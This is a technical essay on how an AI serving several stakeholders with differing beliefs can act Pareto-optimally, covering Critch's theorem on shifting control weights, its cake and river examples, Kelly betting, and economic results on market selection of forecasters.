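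Kurata and Nakamura also consider a new condition under which, if no stakeholder is willing to call one plan at least as good as another, the agent may not do so either. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, both put the probability of some event between 20% and 80%. The status quo is worth 0 to each. A reform is worth 30 to Ann if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and for Bob these values are reversed. At 80% the reform is worth 10 to Ann, so she won't say that the status quo is at least as good. Bob won't either, because at 20% the reform is worth 10 to him. The condition therefore bars the agent from saying it. But the average of their utilities under the reform is −20 whether or not the event happens, so an agent that weighs them equally has to favour the status quo. The condition can hold only if everyone with a positive weight assigns the same exact probabilities, or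 if only one person has any weight.

The politicians have identical credal sets, so even complete agreement about what is plausible is not enough to merge them into one rational agent. The obstacle is a demanding condition that a designer could reasonably reject. Ann and Bob hesitate for opposite reasons, and it is hard to see why their hesitation should bind anyone.

### Weakening unanimity, or giving up the single belief

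Designers can keep an ordinary rational agent if they don't require it to respect every unanimous preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed in 2004 that if the agent must follow unanimous preferences only between plans whose chances everyone agrees on, its utility function can combine all the stakeholders' utilities and its beliefs can combine all their beliefs. The agent will then sometimes refuse a deal that everyone wants, such as Alice and Bob's bet. Mongin, with some reservations, also prefers to give up unanimity rather than rationality. He notes that the observer then has to learn people's beliefs and values separately, instead of just which plans they prefer. The Open Agency Architecture is already meant to record beliefs and values separately.

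A rule that sounds much more modest than unanimity has the same problem. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, starts from the principle that society should defer to a person about choices that affect only that person. This resembles Kosoy's first bargain, which gave nobody a say over how other people's lives feel. But people with different beliefs can disagree about whom a choice affects. Mori's counterexample can be restated with a river that may run low, normal or high. Alice gives these a 50%, 25% and 25% chance, and Bob gives them 25%, 25% and 50%. Of two plans, the first pays Alice if the river is low or normal, and Bob only if it is low. The second pays Alice only if the river is high, and Bob if it is normal or high.

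| | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's chance of payment, according to Alice | 75% | 25% |
| Bob's chance of payment, according to Alice | 50% | 50% |
| Alice's chance of payment, according to Bob | 50% | 50% |
| Bob's chance of payment, according to Bob | 25% | 75% |

Alice thinks the choice between the two plans doesn't affect Bob's prospects, so she considers it hers to make, and she wants the first plan. Bob thinks the same about Alice and wants the second. An AI that promised to leave private matters to each of them would have promised Alice the first plan and Bob the second. Mori solves this by applying the principle only to plans whose chances everyone agrees on. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of what people want for themselves, and the group's belief combines individual beliefs using weights that add up to one.

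The remaining option is to keep unanimity and stop looking for a single group belief. A machine built on Critch's theory starts from the proof's second formula, the weighted sum a·Σ p(s)x(s) + b·Σ q(s)y(s). The drawback is that no fixed set of control weights will describe what the machine does after launch. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) show in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* that the stakeholders' relative weights must change over time, according to how well each one's prior predicted what the machine has observed.

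## How control shifts toward the stakeholder who predicts better

This result gives an exact formula for how control weights must change as the machine observes the world. Critch first proved it in 2017 and later published shorter proofs with Russell and then with Nishant Desai. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch called the theorem easy linear algebra and thought its only special feature was that somebody had bothered to ask the question. He guessed that nobody had asked earlier because researchers who study sequences of decisions rarely work on disagreement, and vice versa.

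### One decision problem for each stakeholder

All three papers describe each stakeholder's outlook as a separate decision problem for the machine, in a standard form called a partially observable Markov decision process. Alice's outlook lists the possible states of the world and gives the probability of each starting state, of each next state after the machine acts, and of each sensor reading in each state. It also includes her utility function, which assigns a number to a whole sequence of states, so she can care about the order of events as well as the final outcome.

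Bob's outlook has the same form but may have different contents. The two outlooks must share only the machine's possible actions, the readings it can receive and the number of time steps. The theorem would still apply if one country modeled the river with a single water level and the other with twelve.

The machine remembers everything it has observed and done. Both stakeholders know its policy before launch, and they still disagree even though each knows what the other believes.

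### A coin that nobody flips

Each stakeholder works out the value of a policy inside their own outlook. Write E₁ for Alice's expected utility and E₂ for Bob's. The machine can draw lots between policies at launch, so the available pairs form a shape without dents, as they did for the two countries. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises

w₁E₁ + w₂E₂

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, neither of them negative.

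Whether the reverse also holds, so that a policy maximising the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, depends on how each paper defines Pareto optimality. Desai and colleagues call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both stakeholders, and the reverse then holds for any such weights. Critch and Russell also rule out a policy if another is better for one stakeholder and just as good for the other, so the reverse is guaranteed only if both weights are above zero. Suppose the robot could water Bob's plants without making Alice worse off. If Bob's weight is zero, letting the plants die maximises the sum as well as watering them does, but it isn't Pareto optimal under the stricter definition.

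In a thought experiment, a coin flip before launch picks Alice with probability w₁ or Bob with probability w₂. The world then works as the chosen person believes, and only that person's utility counts. The machine never sees the result, and its expected payoff is exactly w₁E₁ + w₂E₂. The policy that is best for the weighted sum is therefore also best for a single decision-maker who doesn't know how the coin landed.

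The impossibility theorems don't apply to this merger, even though it looks like the kind they rule out. They assume that an outcome has the same value in every state, but here the value depends on the coin. A cake for Alice is worth 30 if the coin landed on her and nothing if it landed on Bob.

The rest of the proof applies the textbook theory of a single decision-maker:

1. A policy is optimal if, after every history h that could occur, it takes the action with the highest expected utility given h. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, from the 1950s.
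2. Given h, the expected utility of an action a is the probability that the coin landed on Alice times E₁[U₁ | h, a], plus the probability that it landed on Bob times E₂[U₂ | h, a]. Here U₁ and U₂ are their utility functions, and each expectation uses its owner's beliefs, updated on h.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on Alice, given h, is w₁L₁(h) divided by w₁L₁(h) + w₂L₂(h), where L₁(h) and L₂(h) are the two stakeholders' likelihoods.
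4. The divisor is the same for every action, so dropping it changes no choice.

After any history, the machine must therefore choose the action that maximises

w₁L₁(h) · E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂L₂(h) · E₂[U₂ | h, a].

The expectations depend on what the machine will do later, so a solver has to work backwards from the last time step. After any history, each stakeholder's control weight is proportional to their starting weight times the likelihood their beliefs gave that history. Each stakeholder beyond the second adds one more term of the same kind to the formula. If everyone has the same beliefs, their likelihoods are equal, so their relative weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

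The likelihood covers only what the machine observes, given what it did. If the AI opens a dam gate, each country's likelihood depends on how well it predicted the water level with the gate open, and neither gets credit for predicting that the gate would open. If both countries thought an observation was impossible, both likelihoods become zero, and the theorem then allows the machine to do anything. If only one country thought it was impossible, its control weight drops to zero.

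### Where beliefs enter twice

In the formula, a stakeholder's beliefs set the control weight and determine the machine's estimate of what each action is worth to that stakeholder. A decision about the river, with invented numbers, shows that both effects matter.

In March, the AI measures how much snow has fallen in the mountains, then decides whether to hold water in the reservoirs or release it through the turbines. The two countries start with equal control weights. The upstream country had given light snow a 20% chance, and the downstream country had given it a 60% chance. The snow turns out to be light, so their weights become 0.25 and 0.75.

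Releasing the water is worth 10 to the upstream country and holding it is worth 5, in either a dry or a wet summer. For the downstream country, holding is worth 8 in a dry summer and 4 in a wet one, while releasing is worth 2 in a dry summer and 7 in a wet one. After light snow, the downstream country thinks a dry summer has an 80% chance, so it expects holding to be worth 7.2 and releasing 3. The upstream country puts the chance of a dry summer at 30%, and by that forecast holding is worth 5.2 to the downstream country and releasing 5.5.

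| How the AI decides | Score for holding | Score for releasing |
|---|---|---|
| shifted weights, each country's own beliefs | 6.65 | 4.75 |
| equal weights, each country's own beliefs | 6.10 | 6.50 |
| shifted weights, the upstream forecast for both | 5.15 | 6.63 |

The Pareto-optimal rule, in the top row, makes the AI hold the water. If designers drop either half of the rule, the AI releases the water.

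### The cake from start to finish

The cake example shows the effect of the change in weights on its own, because neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour and nothing is left to predict once the robot has seen it. If they start with equal weights of 0.5, a red reading multiplies Alice's by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, giving 0.45 and 0.05. Only the ratio matters, so these can be rescaled to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. Alice gets the whole cake, as she would with any weight above two thirds. A green reading reverses the weights, so Bob gets the whole cake.

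The robot therefore awards the cake by colour. Before launch, both people valued this bet at 27, compared with 20 for an even split. The starting weights need not be equal, and the table shows what the robot does for every starting weight that Alice might negotiate, except at the exact boundaries, where two policies tie.

| Alice's starting weight | If the reading is red | If the reading is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
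|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.947 | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| 0.818 to 0.947 | all to Alice | half each | 29 | 18 |
| 0.182 to 0.818 | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 0.053 to 0.182 | half each | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| below 0.053 | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |

Of the nine possible policies, these five are Pareto-optimal. The bet covers almost two thirds of the range of starting weights, so Alice and Bob could often change the weights without changing what happens to the cake.

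In Critch and Russell's version of the example, Alice and Bob disagree about the cake's real colour. In Critch's first paper and in Desai and colleagues' paper, they disagree about whether the robot's sensors will show a red or a green tint. The arithmetic is the same in both versions, which shows that control goes to whoever best predicts the machine's readings, even if that person is wrong about the world. If a faulty camera gives everything a red tint, Alice gains control for predicting red, even if the cake is green and she didn't know about the fault.

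### Why fixed weights cannot do the same

There is something odd about calling this a shift, since the starting weights w₁ and w₂ never change. With equal starting weights, the robot's plan maximises

0.5 × (0.9 × Alice's utility if red + 0.1 × Alice's utility if green) + 0.5 × (0.1 × Bob's utility if red + 0.9 × Bob's utility if green).

For a red reading, the two terms add up to 0.45 times Alice's utility plus 0.05 times Bob's. The plan included these unequal weights from the beginning, because each person's expected utility already depends on how likely that person thinks red is. If the robot made this plan, saw red and then applied weights of 0.5 and 0.5 again, it would halve the cake and abandon the policy that both owners had preferred.

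Choosing a different fixed weight would not help such a robot, because Alice's weight, r, would have to be at least 2/3 for her to get a red cake and at most 1/3 for Bob to get a green one. Critch and Russell go through the possible values of r to prove that somebody always does worse than under the bet.

If r is below 1/3, Bob always gets the cake, and Alice expects 0 instead of 27. If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always halves the cake, and each person expects 20.

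The case r = 1/3 needs more care, because halving the cake and giving it to Bob both score 20. The robot may break the tie however it likes, and may even let the colour decide. Let q(red) and q(green) be the probabilities that it gives Bob the whole cake instead of halving it. Alice then expects

0.9 × 20 × (1 − q(red)) + 0.1 × 20 × (1 − q(green)) = 20 − 18q(red) − 2q(green).

This is at most 20, and equals 20 only if both probabilities are 0, so Alice always does worse than the 27 she expects from the bet. (The printed proofs in both 2017 papers have her reaching 20 when both probabilities are 1. This is a misprint, since she would then get no cake, and it doesn't affect the conclusion.) The cases r = 2/3 and above are symmetric, with Bob losing instead of Alice.

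Fixed weights can lead to an efficient policy. With r = 1/3, a robot that halves a red cake and gives Bob a green one follows a Pareto-optimal policy worth 18 to Alice and 29 to Bob. A designer could produce four of the five policies in the table by choosing r and the tie-breaking rule. The exception is the bet, the only policy that gives Alice and Bob the same expected utility.

### A machine that settles bets

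In the first of Critch's two interpretations of the formula, the machine settles bets between its owners. In his example, Alice is 90% sure the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, while Bob is 80% sure they won't. Alice can ask for her values to have priority if the Horsemen appear, and offer Bob priority if they don't. Both expect to gain. A policy isn't Pareto optimal if the owners could still make such a bet through it, so a Pareto optimal policy already includes every bet that both would accept.

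Critch and Russell compare the machine to a friend who holds the stakes while two people bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The birth year matters a great deal to the friend, who has to know whom to pay, even though it makes no difference to any decision the two bettors would make separately.

Owners of a powerful AI would have more serious disagreements. MIRI points out that AI developers hold a wide range of beliefs about how difficult it is to align such a system. Suppose two companies share one with equal starting weights, and the first thinks a serious failure in the first year of testing is 70% likely, while the second thinks it is 20% likely. If the failure happens, their control weights become 0.78 and 0.22. The more worried company then has more say over the response to the failure, which seems sensible, but also over everything else the system does, including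 how to divide the profits.

Critch told Filan that making a plan Pareto optimal raises the chance that every party will agree to it. A mediator usually doesn't know how good each party's fallback is, so if a plan leaves a possible improvement unused, one party may find it slightly worse than its fallback and walk away needlessly. Critch said he was describing what efficiency requires, not recommending the result, which he thought could be unfair to people whose beliefs were wrong.

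A NIPS (2018) referee of the paper by Desai and colleagues doubted that people would insist on efficiency. People often prefer a fair deal to an efficient one that favours somebody else. This is a good objection to the policy that always gives Alice the cake. It is weaker against the bet before anyone has seen the cake's colour, because the bet treats Alice and Bob as equally as an even split does, and both expect more from it. Bob would complain only after seeing that the cake was red.

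The same could happen with any contract between people who disagree about the future. Critch and Russell expect efficient contracts to contain hidden bets. They suggest that negotiators might reach agreement more often if they made those bets explicit, provided the parties are still willing to honour the contract once the bets are settled.

### A machine that seems to learn what is right

In Critch's second interpretation, the imaginary coin represents a fact about morality. If the coin lands on Alice, the world works as she believes and her utility function is the correct one to pursue. As the machine observes the world, it updates its probability that the coin landed on Alice. It therefore behaves as though it were discovering whose values are right, although no observation is evidence about values.

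Philosophers usually treat this as a confusion between what is and what ought to be, and Critch agrees that the interpretation is unnatural. But he notes that many people feel that moral questions have right answers, which they can find by observing the world. Perhaps some people act roughly as a Pareto-optimal compromise between several outlooks, each a package of beliefs and values. For example, someone might be torn between two political outlooks. In one, markets soon lift the poor out of poverty, and liberty matters most. In the other, markets leave the poor behind, and equality matters most. If wages at the bottom stagnate for ten years, this person will shift toward the second outlook and start to care more about equality, even though stagnant wages aren't evidence of how much equality matters. To them, the change could feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

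Critch offers this as a possible explanation of a feeling, but gives no evidence that people's minds work this way. It describes the machine accurately, since the coin's probabilities are also the control weights. Critch and Russell left the moral interpretation out of their paper. Desai and colleagues discuss only bets, but they remark that the machine's belief about the coin is also its belief about which utility function is "correct".

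### What the theorem leaves open

Critch's first paper ends with six unsolved problems, ordered from what he judged easiest to hardest. The two easiest arise because weights alone can leave efficient policies tied, as they did on the river. If Alice's starting weight is exactly 9/11, or about 0.818, the bet has the same score as the policy worth 29 to her and 18 to Bob, and so does any lottery between them. If Bob would reject anything worth less than 20 to him, a machine given only the weights might choose a policy he won't accept. Critch suggested adjusting the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier becomes curved and each set of weights selects one point.

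A simpler approach is to give the machine the policy that a bargaining rule selected, instead of only the weights. In this case, any lottery that picks the bet with probability at least 2/9 gives Bob his 20. These two problems are therefore close to solved in theory, if everyone agrees on the rule and the fallbacks.

The third problem is that stakeholders may have information others lack. Alice might want to give up some of her weight in exchange for what Bob knows, but the theorem does not account for such a trade. Critch told Filan in 2020 that sharing information was still "completely missing" from the work.

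Another problem is learning people's beliefs and utility functions, and getting them to be honest about both. There has been progress on the utility functions. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied a robot that watches several people choose between options for themselves, then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Someone who wants to mislead the robot has to take a worse option themselves, which makes lying less attractive. Later that year, a second paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, found that people reveal their preferences through their work if they earn a large enough share of the rewards by their own actions. But in both papers the robot learns about payoffs and adds them up, while Critch's formula also needs each person's probabilities.

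Those probabilities have to be exact, which two of the referees considered unrealistic. This is a serious problem for a design like the Open Agency Architecture, whose world models use credal sets. Suppose Alice puts the chance of a red reading somewhere between 60% and 90%, and Bob puts it between 20% and 70%. If they start with equal weights, Alice's control weight after a red reading could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.82. The robot should halve the cake if her weight is 0.46 and give it all to her if it is 0.82, but the theorem doesn't determine which weight to use.

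Critch thought the hardest problem was that his model treats the machine as separate from the world around it. A real AI is part of the world, so other people could copy or simulate it, predict what it will do and use the prediction to extort concessions from it. Critch warned that stakeholders might unknowingly agree on a policy with this weakness. The proof relies on Bellman's principle, and he knew of no equivalent for a machine that is part of its own environment. In 2020 he added a related shortcoming: people and computers can change their minds just by thinking, without observing anything new, and the theorem doesn't assign a likelihood to such changes.

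Critch and Russell replaced the list of six with a shorter discussion of future work, which adds one more gap in the model. The model's stakeholders have no further role after choosing a policy, but real stakeholders would still be there after launch and would probably keep some control over the system.

### What others have built on it

By the end of 2020, few people had followed up the theorem. Critch told Filan that individual researchers had taken an interest but that no laboratory had taken it up as a group. (Even the name may have put some readers off. One referee objected that the machine doesn't do reinforcement learning, since it has complete models from the start and only has to plan.)

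*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) found that differences in patience cause much the same problem as differences in belief. Suppose a household robot can either work or play each day. Alice values a day's work at 0.3, and each day of delay multiplies its value to her by 0.9. Bob values a day's play at 0.5, and each day of delay halves its value to him. If the robot adds their values with equal weights, playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever is worth 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever is worth 3.20. So the robot plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same weights and puts off work again, so it ends up playing forever, which has the lowest total value of the three plans.

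Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose a robot must be rational, give every stakeholder some influence, be indifferent whenever all of them are, and still prefer tomorrow the plan it makes today. If the stakeholders differ in patience, no robot can meet these conditions when its reward for an action ignores its past actions. Pitis avoids the problem by letting the reward depend on the past, which requires one extra number per stakeholder.

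Critch's formula suggests how this works. Suppose each day multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.5. On the first day, play scores 0.5 and work scores 0.3. On the second day, play scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the robot starts working and never stops. Here the discount for delay replaces the likelihood in the formula, and the impatient stakeholder loses control to the patient one.

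Unlike Critch, Pitis assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Pitis also criticizes the bargain that Desai and colleagues describe, arguing that when the machine is better informed than its owners, a policy that is optimal by the owners' beliefs leaves them worse off as a group than they could be, so designers should try to bring those beliefs together.

The online essay *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* connects the theorem to the Kelly criterion, a rule for what fraction of your money to bet when you think the odds are in your favour. If you have a probability p of winning and a win multiplies your stake by r, the fraction is (p − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r). Suppose Alice and Bob have $50 each and bet at even odds on the colour of the cake. Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each bets 80% of their money, or $40. If the cake is red, Alice ends up with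 $90 and Bob with $10, the same proportions as their control weights. This holds in general when the odds reflect the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by their money. A note under the essay traces this part to a 2012 economics paper. If Alice and Bob bet more cautiously, the money would move less than the theorem requires.

The essay calls this puzzling. The usual case for Kelly betting assumes that each doubling of your wealth is worth the same to you, but doublings of control over a machine are rarely worth the same. Raising Alice's weight from 0.6 to 0.7 gets her the whole cake, so raising it further to 0.9 gets her nothing more. A selfish gambler would take such thresholds into account, but the formula doesn't. The essay concludes that the stakeholders' bets are best understood as altruistic, since they keep the whole group's policy efficient.

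A reader replied that selfishness is enough to explain them. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, so if the value of half a cake rises from 20, they will prefer the bet to an even split until half a cake is worth 27 to them. The robot switches to an even split at the same point, because after a red reading it compares the value of half a cake with 0.9 × 30 = 27.

The reply seems right, and it also explains what a losing stakeholder's remaining weight is for. The 0.1 that Bob keeps after a red reading reflects how badly he was willing to be treated in a case he thought unlikely. He can't spend it like $10, but it still limits what the robot may do to him. If the robot could fetch medicine worth 100 to Bob by delaying Alice's cake, a loss of 2 to her, it would fetch the medicine, because Bob's weighted gain of 0.1 × 100 = 10 exceeds Alice's weighted loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

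## Who keeps influence in the long run

Bob's weight of 0.1 was enough to get him the medicine, but it can fall much further. Suppose that he and Alice start with equal weights and the robot makes ten independent observations. Alice had predicted each observed result with 60% probability, and Bob with 40%. Every observation then multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Since 1.5¹⁰ is about 58, ten observations turn equal weights into about 98 to 2. The medicine's value to Bob, 100, is now weighted down to 1.7. The delay's harm to Alice, 2, is weighted to 1.97, so the robot no longer fetches the medicine.

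Alice would be lucky to win ten times in a row, but if she is right that events go her way 60% of the time, she will win about 30 of 50 observations and lose 20. Those ten extra wins produce the same weights as ten straight wins, 98 to 2. A household robot might take weeks to reach those weights, but an AI with thousands of sensors could be much faster. Negotiating a large starting weight gives only limited protection. If Bob had started with 0.9, ten straight observations against him would reduce his weight to 0.135.

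A stakeholder who gave zero probability to something that then happens loses all influence for good, because no later success can raise a weight of zero. Bob can avoid this by giving a 1% chance to Alice's whole account of the world. His likelihood is then at least 1% of hers whatever happens, so if they start with equal weights, her weight can never be more than 100 times his. If his own account turns out to be right, including hers lowers his likelihood by at most 1%.

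### When the weights settle

Bob's 1% meets the condition of a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online economics course, explains it. Suppose two people watch the same observations forever, and Bob gives some probability to every event that Alice thinks possible. Then Alice can be certain that Bob's predictions about the entire future will converge with hers, and that the ratio of their likelihoods will settle at a number above zero, which leaves both of them with some weight. If she also gives some probability to every event that Bob thinks possible, he can be certain of the same things.

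The events in this theorem include facts about the whole endless sequence. If Alice is sure that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and Bob is sure that it's 40%, neither rules out any particular run of flips. But Alice is certain that the long-run share of heads will be 60%, and Bob considers that impossible. They will never agree, and each expects the other's weight to shrink towards zero.

People who are willing to learn do better, though perhaps not as well as they would hope. In the lecture's example, a sceptic at first gives heads an 11% chance, an optimist gives it 89%, and both revise their views after every flip. The coin really lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 simulated flips, they give the next one a 64% and a 65% chance of heads, so they almost agree. But the sceptic's likelihood is only 1.7% of the optimist's. If they had started with equal control weights, the sceptic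 would now have 0.017, and this would settle at about 0.013. (With a fixed bias like this one, a related theorem guarantees the agreement, because Blackwell and Dubins's condition doesn't hold.)

A stakeholder can therefore lose nearly all control to someone they now agree with about everything the machine observes. The final ratio of their weights depends on how plausible each person found the true bias before the first flip. If the coin had been fair, the sceptic and the optimist would have returned to equal weights.

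When stakeholders don't learn, the long-run winner is the one whose beliefs have the smaller *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. This is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's true probability to its believed probability. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* points out that the winner's beliefs can be wrong, as long as they are less wrong than the loser's.

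Two people can also be equally wrong, as Alice and Bob would be if the coin were fair. Their weights then swing indefinitely between values near 0 and values near 1. After 100 flips, there is a 37% chance that one of them has at least 98% of the control through luck alone.

### A machine on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the shifting weights in a modified version of FrozenLake, a simulated grid on which a machine moves north, south, east or west. The first stakeholder wants the machine to reach goal 1 and believes its moves never fail. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes each move has a 20% chance of taking it to the wrong neighbouring square.

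In the first run, moves never failed. The machine set off towards goal 2, in the top right corner. Each successful move multiplied the second stakeholder's relative weight by 0.8. After eight moves, that weight would have been multiplied by 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so equal starting weights would have become 0.86 and 0.14. By the ninth frame, after eight successful moves, the machine had turned towards goal 1.

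In the second run, moves did fail 20% of the time, and the first move failed. The first stakeholder had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and the machine went to goal 2. Being certain is a lopsided bet because each success raises the first stakeholder's relative weight by only a quarter, while a single failure ends their influence.

The researchers also estimated how much reward the losing stakeholder would expect at each step. They ran 100 simulations from the machine's current position and weights, in a world that worked as the loser believed, and averaged the loser's reward. In the second run, the first stakeholder lost hope at the slip. In the first run, the second stakeholder thought goal 2 was very likely until the machine turned, when their expectations fell sharply.

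This stakeholder's weight had been falling since the first move, but their optimism made sense because they thought any five moves had a 67% chance of including a slip, which would have given them full control. Desai and colleagues warn that a party who no longer expects much from the machine may be tempted to stop cooperating.

The experiment shows the method behaving as the theorem predicts, but it had only one run in each world and no real parties who could walk out. Its most useful lesson is that stakeholders who judge a shared AI only by its current behavior may get no warning before it turns away from their goal.

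### How markets select forecasters

Economists had already studied the same arithmetic to find out who gets rich. In the early 1950s, Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman suggested that markets move money from people who predict badly to people who predict well. In 2000, Alvaro Sandroni worked out reasonably general conditions under which this happens. *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* (Beker, 2016), a set of lecture slides, lists them. Traders must be able to bet on every possible event, their incomes must have an upper limit, they must be equally patient, and at least one of them must eventually make accurate predictions. Traders whose predictions never become accurate then lose all their wealth in the long run, whatever their appetite for risk.

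Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that only beliefs and patience determine whose share vanishes in any Pareto-optimal division of goods. This matters for Critch's machine because it also follows a Pareto-optimal policy. QuantEcon's lecture on markets describes a planner who collects everyone's income and shares it out, using weights on different people that change by the same formula as control weights. In the lecture's example, each person's share of the wealth would change in the same way if they traded freely instead.

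Patience can make up for bad predictions. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) give each trader a score equal to the logarithm of their discount factor, minus the divergence of their beliefs from the truth. Anyone without the highest score eventually loses their wealth. Suppose an event happens half the time. A trader who believes this, but values next year's income at 95% of this year's, scores −0.051. Another who thinks the event has a 60% chance, but values next year's income at 99%, scores −0.030. The patient trader ends up with all the wealth, and from then on market prices reflect the wrong belief.

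Open-mindedness can also reduce a person's influence. Under a theorem in Beker's slides, a learner who starts with a broad range of possibilities loses to one who starts with a narrower range that contains the truth. Suppose Alice is certain that a coin is fair, while Bob thinks every bias equally likely. The coin is fair, and exactly half of the first 10,000 flips are heads. Bob now gives heads a 50% chance on the next flip, just as Alice does, but their weights, which started equal, are 0.988 for her and 0.012 for him, because he spread his early bets over many possibilities while she put everything on the right one. Bob's predictions still fail Sandroni's test of accuracy, which covers the endless future, because he gives zero probability to a long-run share of heads of exactly one half.

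Selection for accurate beliefs can fail when people can't bet on everything. Blume and Easley found a case in which a trader with correct beliefs is driven out of the market. A Pareto-optimal policy doesn't have this limit on betting, because it settles every bet the stakeholders would accept.

The traders in the main example of *The Market Organism* are in effect Kelly bettors, so their wealth moves exactly as control weights do. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer and Langford (2012) proved that the price in such a market is a forecast that updates by Bayes' rule and, over time, predicts nearly as well as the best trader. The group gets a good forecast because wealth shifts away from the bad forecasters, who are eventually ruined.

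*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes how the standard theory lets people borrow up to the value of everything they will ever earn. Few lenders in ordinary markets would offer that, and bankruptcy laws let debtors start again. Owners of a superintelligent AI could come much closer to betting everything, because the AI might control most of what they live on.

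### Why both sides sign and one regrets it

Before the robot looks at the cake, Alice expects her weight after the reading to be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and Bob expects the same for his. The two weights must add up to 1, so these expectations can't both be right.

The same thing happens whenever stakeholders disagree about what the machine will observe. A neutral observer who thought Alice and Bob equally likely to be right would expect Alice's weight to stay at 0.5 on average. Alice expects it to rise, because she considers the readings that raise it more likely than the observer does. Bob expects his own weight to rise for the same reason, and would still expect this after a long series of losses if he kept his beliefs about the future. This makes the deal easy to sign, and may help keep a losing stakeholder loyal while there are still observations left to predict.

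Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing, when an even split would have given him 20. By his own earlier beliefs he made a good bet, but he would now like to get out of the contract. Economic models often avoid this problem by assuming that contracts are enforced. In QuantEcon's lecture, people make all their trades once, before the economy starts, and an unexplained "enforcement" procedure forces them to deliver.

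If the loser could always insist on an even split, Alice and Bob would each get 20 whatever the colour, and would lose the extra 7 they both expected from the bet. Before launch, both therefore want to make renegotiation difficult. A machine that no owner can alter would be the strongest commitment. It would also be dangerous, because denying the loser an off switch would also deny one to an engineer who finds a fault.

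The Open Agency Architecture's time limits offer a compromise. Stakeholders settle their bets within the term of one agreement, then bargain again. If each agreement starts from fresh weights, nobody's influence can keep shrinking for decades. But they give up any bet that takes longer than one term to settle, which may be a large sacrifice if they disagree mostly about the distant future. Fresh weights also don't undo what the winner did while in control. If the upstream country used its term to build another dam, it enters the next negotiation with a better fallback.

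### Floors and their cost

Designers could also promise in advance that a stakeholder's losses will eventually stop. Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns*, studied an economy in which anyone may leave at any time and live on their own income forever. They call a plan enforceable if nobody would ever gain by leaving, and look for the plans that are Pareto optimal among the enforceable ones. Under these plans, the weights keep changing, but even a trader who never gives up a wrong belief always keeps a share above some minimum. Beker and Espino wanted to explain patterns in American stock returns, but the same condition describes a stakeholder who can leave a shared AI project.

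Suppose Alice and Bob can each walk away after seeing the cake's colour and get something worth 10. The robot then has to give the loser at least 10. After a red reading, the best way to do this is to toss a fair coin to decide whether to give Alice the whole cake or halve it. The coin toss is worth 25 to Alice and 10 to Bob, who has to decide whether to stay before the coin lands. After a green reading, the robot does the same with their roles reversed. Before launch, each expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5.

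The table compares this guarantee with floors on the control weights themselves.

| Rule | What the loser gets | What each expects before launch |
|---|---|---|
| no floor | 0 | 27 |
| no weight below 0.2 | 0 | 27 |
| nobody gets less than 10 | 10 | 23.5 |
| no weight below 0.4 | 20 | 20 |

A floor of 0.2 on the weights does nothing for Bob, because the robot still gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is 0.8. A floor of 0.4 makes the robot halve the cake every time, which removes the bet. The guarantee lets designers choose a result between these two, but each unit they promise the loser lowers expected utility by 0.35. A weight affects how the machine makes trade-offs, so what a stakeholder gets from it depends on which options come up. Designers who want to protect losing stakeholders should therefore guarantee outcomes, as davidad's minimum standard of living would.

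Another possibility is to slow the shift. Cautious gamblers often bet only a fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends. Beygelzimer and Langford show that these gamblers behave like full Kelly bettors whose beliefs lie between the gamblers' own and the market's. If Alice and Bob bet half the Kelly amount, a red reading would change equal weights to 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice would still get the whole cake. At a quarter of the Kelly amount, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, the robot would halve the cake, and the gain from betting would disappear.

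All these losses are calculated from Alice's and Bob's own probabilities, and at least one of the two is mistaken. Blume and colleagues therefore also judge plans by the true probabilities. They prove that if people are equally patient, a plan that is Pareto optimal under the true probabilities never lets anyone's share shrink towards zero, unless it gave that person nothing from the start. In their simulations, some limits on trading did better than unrestricted markets across much of the range of possible true probabilities.

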